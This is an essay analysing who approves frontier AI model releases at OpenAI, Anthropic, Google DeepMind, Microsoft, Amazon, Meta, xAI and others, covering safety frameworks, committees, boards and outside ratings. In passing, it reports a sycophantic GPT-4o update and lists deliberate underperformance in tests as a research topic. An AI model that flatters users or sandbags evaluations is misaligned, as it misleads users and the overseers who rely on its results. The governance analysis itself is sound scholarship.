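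Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair, and decides whether to reappoint members when their one-year terms end. It can make decisions without SAG's participation, which OpenAI explains by saying that SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster". That concern is reasonable, because a group that never finished its review could block a launch without arguing against it. But a deadline would have addressed the concern, and the rule lets Leadership decide without SAG even when SAG is on time.

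The framework limits what Leadership may approve. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model at the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. SAG assesses whether they do, but Leadership can reject the assessment, so the person who decides whether to launch also makes management's final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from SAG. The remaining check is the board, which can reverse Leadership's decisions, and whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review them.

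A chief executive who overruled SAG would at least leave evidence inside the company. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Many executives would hesitate to overrule a written safety recommendation that their staff can read. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish the capability results and the reasoning behind the decision, but not SAG's recommendation or the name of the person who decided.

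Even so, this arrangement deals with part of the problem of many hands, because whoever acts as Leadership cannot say that a committee made the choice. In Braham and van Hees's terms, that person comes close to being a dictator, since only the board can force a different outcome. The weak point is that the chief executive can designate someone else to decide. OpenAI has not committed to announcing when this happens, and the framework contains no rule on whether the chief executive still answers for the decision. People inside the company presumably know who made each decision, but outsiders would need OpenAI to disclose it before they could question the right person.

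Leadership and SAG also depend on the people who prepare their evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to TNW, the division by subject is not in dispute.

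TNW argued that a named team had previously decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so people could identify who was responsible afterwards. Under the framework this was never quite true, since SAG judges the capability level and Leadership takes the final decision. The reorganisation has more effect on who sees all the evidence together. Specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better, as TNW acknowledges, and warnings sent to a central team can be filed and never acted on. But if the biology and cybersecurity specialists each see only their own results, the head of safety and SAG have to notice any danger that arises from the combination, and they would find it hard to plead ignorance if they missed it.

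SAG's work now extends beyond launches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that SAG may review decisions at each stage and that the SSC oversees them. The word "may" suggests that some decisions about internal use could be made without SAG's review. SAG does appear to have the final say on whether to publish a safety incident when staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞.

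### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI gave examples of the safeguards a High model would need but had not yet worked out what a Critical model would need. As a stopgap, it wrote that if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

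On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, so the framework had not yet been updated.

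On 1 September, OpenAI firmly rated Astra as Critical under the 2025 definition. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It also concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI soon released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* describes as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework before the release.

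Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. Its August post described definite requirements. For example, staff had to isolate risky work from the internet, and if the monitoring system raised its most serious kind of alert, they were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. One could call these requirements a Critical standard published in a different place. OpenAI did pause work, and it wrote that the new controls had brought great cost and delays to its research.

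Companies set thresholds in advance so that nobody has to invent the rules while a launch is waiting. OpenAI had defined the Critical level of danger beforehand but not the safeguards for it, so it worked those out in the same weeks that it was preparing a Critical model for release. Whoever accepted the remaining risk therefore had far more discretion than the words "halt further development" suggest. The framework gives that decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee. OpenAI's posts of August and September use "we" throughout, as does its explanation of the sycophantic update of April 2025.

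### Two approvers at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules centre on the Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and outside experts usually comment.

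The chief executive and the RSO then review and approve the report. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust therefore usually learn of the decision after the two executives have made it.

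The policy seems to require both executives to agree, which would let either stop a release. If so, sharing the decision doesn't dilute responsibility. Each approval is necessary, so each executive helps to cause the release and can't excuse themselves by blaming the other. However, the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it doesn't settle who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can do both, the RSO may be able to refuse a release only if they are willing to lose the post. Bovens saw the same difficulty in expecting employees to act on their own judgement.

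The policy also lists particular duties for the RSO:

- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy
- checking major contracts against it
- overseeing how the company carries it out, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone has broken it, although staff can choose to report to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO

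The power to interpret the policy is probably the most important in practice, because so many of its terms call for judgement. For example, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, so somebody has to decide whether a new model meets that description.

Anthropic's policy requires both executives to approve Risk Reports, but the company also releases models between reports. For those releases, the clearest provision is the RSO's duty to approve deployment decisions. The chief executive would surely have a say in a major launch, but the policy doesn't make clear whether their formal approval is necessary.

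At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the LTBT. This is stricter than at OpenAI, where management can change the framework. Anthropic must also tell its board promptly about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one of its recipients must be a director.

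In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The July 2026 policy refers only to "a designated member of staff" and does not prevent the RSO from holding another senior post. Someone who leads research and also approves its products has an obvious conflict of interest, but will understand the models better than a compliance officer would and have fewer excuses for missing a danger. The public can weigh these considerations only if Anthropic keeps it informed about who the RSO is and what else they do.

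### How Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

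The difference is largest for models that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even people backed by the most powerful states could not use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is more modest. It will carry out ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Under the old approach, Anthropic would have had to stop if a model reached this level before the company could make the strong argument. It may now continue if the chief executive and the RSO conclude that the benefits justify the risks, and the Risk Report must explain why.

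Anthropic also sets goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress on them openly. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two of them by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A developer can nearly always meet goals like these, because it controls whether it launches a project or finishes a report. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

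Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The second is that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards will be enough. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to ask for a convincing argument that the risk is low.

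There is evidence for the second reason. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for automated AI research, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A rule based on a threshold works badly when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it.

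The same episode supports a serious objection to relying on commitments to pause. Two weeks after the company admitted that a model was hard to place below the threshold, it published a policy that loosened the consequences of crossing such thresholds. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when pausing would be expensive. If the company can drop the commitment as that moment approaches, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one. In a smaller precedent, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late. The new version of its policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which the company said would avoid rushed, low-quality testing. The company may well have been right, but the change shows how easily it can treat missing a requirement as a reason to relax it.

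The argument about competitors can also be challenged because it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it, which any developer can believe about itself. Like Thompson's official who stays in office to keep out someone worse, Anthropic needs evidence that its presence makes a difference. When the company relies on this sort of reasoning, its policy requires some evidence in the Risk Report, which must discuss the benefits of going ahead and what the company has done to encourage regulation. But the people who want to go ahead approve that discussion, and the yearly outside review of the policy covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it decided well.

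The two decision owners used to ask whether the required safeguards were in place, and under version 3.0 they ask whether the risks are worth taking. This makes it much harder to show that they have broken a rule, but it also takes away an excuse. After a disaster, they can no longer say that the model met a fixed standard and the standard was wrong. They have to defend their own judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the Risk Report will contain the reasons. Version 3.0 therefore weakened a forward-looking duty to hold models back, while making it clearer what the two executives should answer for afterwards. That is a poor exchange if the harm is irreversible, or if nobody with power over the executives questions them.

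Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it likes, as version 3.1 made explicit in April, but this does not commit it to pausing.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

Both companies have planned for a competitor that behaves recklessly. Executives might otherwise offer the excuse, after releasing a model, that a rival would have released a similar one anyway. The companies' plans make that reasoning an official step in the decision.

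| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Risk from the industry's models is high, and Anthropic argues that its own add relatively little |
| What the company may do | Adjust the safeguards it requires of itself | Go ahead despite the high overall risk |
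| Conditions | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards that still protect better than the rival's | A written comparison with rivals, an account of the benefits, and a record of its efforts to promote regulation |
| Who must agree | Leadership | Chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT, if the argument plays a major role |
| What the public learns | That OpenAI has made the adjustment, with information to support its claims | The analysis in the Risk Report, apart from redactions |

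OpenAI has a general rule against releasing dangerous models without sufficient safeguards, but a rival's conduct can justify an exception. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that has reached its threshold for automated AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all the competitors who have such models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. If even one reckless competitor were close behind, neither condition would hold, and Anthropic would have no specific promise to delay.

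OpenAI's conditions are firmer in one respect, because it must remain more protective than the rival. But this requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Anthropic sets no such minimum. It relies on getting more people to agree, including trustees who don't profit from the release. Any of them can refuse, and those who approve share responsibility for the decision.

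Both clauses are also easier to avoid than they look. OpenAI has SAG consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards for a deployment. A rival's careless release can therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, without the company invoking the exception or announcing anything. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve a decision only if the comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in it. The RSO makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, so the two executives largely decide whether they need that approval.

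### Harms that neither framework covers

A release can do great damage without involving anything on these lists. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Many social harms fail at least one of these tests. If a model makes millions of people more dependent on it, for instance, the harm may be gradual, and researchers may not agree on how to measure it.

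OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in version 2 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company now addresses persuasion through its usage policies, misuse investigations and Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, which includes models that deliberately underperform in tests. The topics on this list have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, but some can lead to extra requirements once a model is High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control over a model as a risk.

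OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The framework doesn't cover flattery, and it applies to a minor update only if the update might cross a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The rule that the chief executive or a designee must accept the residual risk therefore probably didn't apply to that release.

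Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Its list of catastrophic risks also differs from OpenAI's, as none of its four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Anthropic can still analyse cyberattacks in a Risk Report, because the four thresholds are a minimum, but it has not committed to doing so.

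Neither company's framework identifies who accepts the risk of harms it doesn't cover. That may be the head of a product, a policy team or the chief executive, and it may vary between launches. The people who decide which harms a framework covers therefore also decide which releases need a named official's approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear, and Leadership decides whether to add a new kind of danger. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets the policy's scope, and the board must approve any change to the policy.

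## What do other developers disclose about who decides?

Anyone with questions about who is responsible for a release at OpenAI or Anthropic knows to start with the chief executive. Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but none of them makes clear who approves a release. Among the other developers, Microsoft comes closest to identifying who decides, by giving the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme.

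The frameworks differ in age. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and the company was still testing a model against its thresholds in October, according to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). xAI (2026), now part of SpaceX, put a new framework into effect on 30 June. For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the table gives the provisions that METR reproduced in December 2025, and "not disclosed" means that those provisions do not answer the question. Meta has since updated its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating by a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. The index also reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has no published framework.

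The column on vetoes lists people other than the approver who could stop a release or withdraw a model later.

| Developer | Who prepares the evidence? | Who reviews it? | Who approves release? | Who else can veto or reverse? | Is a person or post identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Yes |
| Anthropic | Specialist staff | Colleagues and usually outside experts | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT, in limited cases | Yes, both |
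| Google DeepMind | "internal and external experts as needed" | "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" | "the appropriate governance function" | Not disclosed | No |
| Meta | "internal and, where appropriate, external experts" | Research or product teams, and other reviewers "as needed" | "a leadership team" | Not disclosed | No |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | The executives who approve | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | Not disclosed, beyond "board oversight" | Yes, as a group |
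| Amazon | "The team performing the Critical Capability Threshold evaluations" | "Amazon's senior leadership" | Senior leadership approves safeguards; final decision-maker not disclosed | Not disclosed | Only for receiving warnings |
| xAI | Not disclosed | "legal and compliance reviews" | Not disclosed | "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | No, only "risk owners" |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |

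These descriptions come from the companies themselves and can't show whether anyone followed the procedures. A committee with the power to refuse a release may have used it often or never. A gap in the table doesn't mean that nobody is in charge, because staff at the company probably know who makes the decision even if the company hasn't told the public.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model that reaches one needs a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company then releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". This function has the power to approve a release, but the company doesn't identify it, and "appropriate"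 could mean different bodies for different models. The same function can let staff skip the full capability assessment for a small release, for example to a few trusted testers.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), from two months earlier, is more specific and describes "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". The forum is probably the governance function the framework refers to, although neither document makes the connection. Google does not list the forum's members or explain how they settle disagreements.

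The company is more open about who leads its other councils. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president for responsibility Helen King co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the project teams. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which works on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but only makes recommendations.

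The public therefore knows who leads the two mostly advisory bodies, but not who sits on the one that gives approval. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) gave the Responsibility and Safety Council a somewhat larger role, including implementing safeguards, but still no power to stop a launch. After a harmful release, Ibrahim, King or Legg might truthfully say that they had only given advice. Thompson would want to know how much influence their advice had, which outsiders cannot find out.

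Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance. Google writes there that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities at every level of the organisation, but does not say what they are. A staff member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, thought the update was an improvement overall but complained that this section does not explain "who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree". Google publishes far more about its evidence. The Gemini 4 Argon report is more than 90 pages long and includes tests by outside organisations.

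For some of the hardest judgements in its framework, Google identifies the decision-maker only as "we". Google can count the risk from its own model as low if other companies already offer a similarly capable one with few safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic reason similarly about rivals. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It would be especially useful to know who makes this judgement about open release, because nobody can recall weights after publication.

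### The executives at Microsoft and Amazon

At Microsoft, someone must recommend a release in writing and argue that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program", or their delegates, then make the final decision.

Microsoft also makes these officers responsible for checking that the recommendation reflects "a good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do. An officer who approved a model based on a thin report could not easily plead ignorance or blame the testers, because judging the quality of the testers' work was part of the officer's job.

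The rule is less clear about how many people decide. "Officers" is plural, but it isn't obvious whether all of them must agree or any one can approve. The reference to delegates creates the same difficulty as OpenAI's designee. The only individual post named in the provisions is the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to Microsoft's practices under the framework.

If a model exceeds one of Amazon's thresholds, the evaluation team must report this to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the plan for safeguards, and later reviews the tests of those safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". Amazon doesn't explain who belongs to senior leadership, or whether the same people make the final decision.

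After a harmful release, then, an investigator could work out who at Amazon should have received the warning but not who approved the launch. Knowing who should have been warned is still useful, because those three people would find it hard to claim that they didn't know. But it would be unfair to treat them as the decision owners. The Chief Security Officer might have argued against the release and lost, while the senior vice-president runs the team that built the model and has an obvious interest in launching it. Microsoft avoids this problem by sending the evidence to the same officers who decide.

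### Meta's leadership team and xAI's risk owners

Meta's procedure ends with "a leadership team", which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta doesn't say which leaders are on the team or whether the same people decide each time. The company also promises to "stop development" if a model would enable a catastrophe and it can't reduce the risk, but it doesn't name anyone responsible for keeping that promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) also found that decision-making authority in Meta's framework "remains unclear".

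xAI's term "risk owners" sounds like an answer to the problem of many hands. In ordinary risk management, the owner of a risk is a particular person who has to deal with it. But xAI uses the term in its section on reporting incidents, where risk owners are supposed to reduce the risks that the company has identified and watch for emergencies. xAI gives neither their names nor their posts, and it doesn't give them any power over releases. An engineer could own the risk of cyberattacks at xAI and have no authority to delay a model that makes such attacks easier. This engineer would have a forward-looking duty without the freedom to fulfil it, which is one of the ways that a responsibility void can arise.

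xAI undertakes to release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who determines this. The wording follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI almost word for word. That code is meant for many companies with different structures, and each company is also supposed to define who is responsible for what. xAI has not published its own allocation of responsibilities. It also doesn't give any role to executives at SpaceX, its parent company, so outsiders can't tell whether someone there could overrule xAI's staff.

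xAI's new framework is firmer in one respect, because it makes an acceptable level of risk a precondition for public release. But it refers to "risk tiers" without giving figures, whereas the earlier framework contained numerical thresholds. Without published figures, much more depends on the judgement of whoever decides.

### Chinese developers without a framework

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team, so outsiders at least know where the evidence might come from. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and has some arrangements for responding to incidents, but the institute found no clear governance structure at the company. None of this identifies who approves a release.

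Chinese developers work under binding national laws, local regulations and technical standards, and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies, so we can't conclude that nobody reviews these models. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of these rules. It still criticised the three companies for deferring to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. Obeying the government may show that a company broke no rule, but someone at the company still chose to release the model.

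DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models and can't take them back. The approval was therefore the only point at which a person could have prevented the harm, and the company has disclosed nothing about it. The gap also exists outside China. The institute gives the French developer Mistral the same advice to publish a full framework and governance structure.

### When the decision belongs to a committee or to "leadership"

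Naming a committee can be enough to identify the people responsible if the company also discloses who sits on it and how it decides. G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees all its frontier models. The company lists the board's four members by post: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. After a bad decision, an investigator could ask each of them what they knew and whether they objected.

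If a committee's members are unknown, each of them can leave the committee as a whole to answer for its decisions. It also matters whether a chair settles disagreements or the members vote, because a panel that votes on each requirement separately can approve a model that all its members oppose. Google's Launch Review forum could work either way, so outsiders can't tell whether the people responsible for its decisions are merely hidden or whether its procedure sometimes leaves no one responsible.

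"Leadership" is usually vaguer than a committee because it describes a person's rank, while a committee has definite members on any given date. Dozens of executives at a large company could count as senior leadership, and each could later say that the others had handled a particular launch. The word is clear enough if a company defines it, as OpenAI did by specifying that "Leadership" means one person.

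A company can disclose who decides in a few words. According to METR, the Canadian developer Cohere states in one sentence that its chief executive delegates final authority over whether products are ready to its Chief Scientist. Naver, in South Korea, gives the final decision on risks to its board or the board's risk management committee. These companies operate on a smaller scale than Google or Amazon, which may have many launches under way at once and might reasonably assign them to different people. But a larger company could publish those assignments by job title without revealing anything useful to an attacker, so secrecy is a weak reason for withholding them.

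### What outside ratings measure

For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The index has 37 indicators in six domains, two of which relate to who decides. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field against fixed standards, and could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute then averaged the grades.

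| Developer | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C (2.01) |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D | F | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F (0.33) |

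The order roughly matches how much each company reveals about its decision-makers, but neither domain measures this directly. Only one of the four indicators for safety frameworks concerns governance, and it combines clear ownership of risks with independent oversight, safety culture and openness about incidents. In the other domain, three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− for safety frameworks, although neither has published one, because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. xAI's grade predates its June framework. The institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

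Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". This criticism is not entirely independent of xAI's grade in the index. Hedley's organisation had co-written a letter about safety at SpaceX before the company's stock-market filing, and the advocacy group Encode signed it. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, sits on the panel that graded xAI for the index.

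The index's written comments are more informative than its grades. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both received a C overall, but the institute criticized them for different reasons. It found it unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind, which leaves outsiders unable to identify the decision owner, and it recommended appointing an executive risk officer. At OpenAI, its concern was that a publicly identifiable decision owner has too few limits, and it advised removing leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

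## Can a board or a trust stop a release?

Directors have the legal power to stop almost any release, because they can give the executives orders or dismiss them. To use that power, they need to hear about a model and its dangers before launch, have time to examine the evidence, and be independent enough to oppose executives they work with regularly. Directors who lack these things will have good excuses if a release goes badly, so a powerful board doesn't necessarily add anyone who can be held responsible for the outcome.

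### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's directors had broad authority in November 2023. The company was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

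One of them, Helen Toner, gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events.

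In management's defence, ChatGPT looked minor at the time. OpenAI called it a research preview and based it on a kind of model that customers could already use. But if that is why nobody told the board, staff were deciding which launches were important enough to mention, and they misjudged the most consequential one in the company's history. The directors found out too late to approve or veto the launch and could only have reversed it.

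After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal for OpenAI, which published only a summary of the review. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, had prompted the decision. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode is therefore not an example of a board trying to stop a dangerous model, but it is still relevant to releases because directors get most of their information from the chief executive. If they can't rely on that information, they can't judge whether a model is safe.

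In May 2026, a jury heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. A director who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman testified, and Piedmont Exedra reported that the testimony suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. The jury sided with OpenAI. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The ruling doesn't settle how well management had kept the directors informed.

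OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman and used it, but they could not make employees and investors accept the decision. A board that halted a valuable model might face the same reaction. Its position would probably be stronger if it could explain publicly what was wrong with the model.

### The authority to halt a model

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and appointed Altman, its chief executive, as a member (OpenAI, 2024). He was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, the company made the committee an independent body without him. According to The Decoder, its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo,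 the only director to keep his seat after voting to dismiss Altman. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

The committee's authority became much firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware each set conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, which nobody else can force it to give up.

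The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board. The memorandum confirms that the SSC can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee could therefore stop a release even if the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agreed that the model satisfied the Preparedness Framework. It is hard for executives to weaken the committee quietly, because OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing this authority, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

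The committee can also consider harms that the framework leaves out. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential dangers. Fortune's examples include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. By that description, the committee could have stopped the sycophantic update of April 2025, which the Preparedness Framework probably didn't cover. But OpenAI had described the committee's job as overseeing "major model releases", and the April update was one in a series of changes to an existing model, so the committee may never have heard about it, even if it had the authority to stop it.

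It is less clear whether the SSC must approve a release before it happens or can only block it. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the committee has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives "all final decisions" to the chief executive or a designee, though it predates the restructuring.

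These descriptions are compatible if a release needs approval from both the chief executive and the committee. The committee's members would then share responsibility for every model they clear, a responsibility they could more easily deny if they held only a veto. The contract would probably settle whether both must approve, and the California attorney general is entitled to a copy, but OpenAI has not published it. The company also hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by lawyers at two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public.

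### Has the committee ever used it?

In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. Six months later, he testified in the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that there were two occasions when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

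This is the best public evidence that a board-level body has changed the timing of frontier releases. It also suggests the committee normally reviews important models before launch, so its role is closer to routine approval than to a veto held in reserve. But Kolter spoke of requests, while the memorandum lets the committee give orders. He is not known to have identified the models or explained what was wrong with them, and there is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a release.

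The committee's part in more recent decisions is harder to trace. OpenAI's post of 1 September 2026 explaining the delay to Astra does not mention the committee, and neither does the safety overview OpenAI published at launch. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that later that month the company chose not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have insisted on this, or management may have decided before the committee had to.

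### What the committee gets to see

The memorandum gives Kolter some protection against learning about a launch on social media. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever information those directors regularly receive, as well as anything else they receive about safety and security. But these rights depend on what management tells the company's directors. If management tells them nothing about a launch, as Toner says happened with ChatGPT, these rights won't inform Kolter of it either. The committee can and evidently does ask its own questions, but it has to know enough to ask them.

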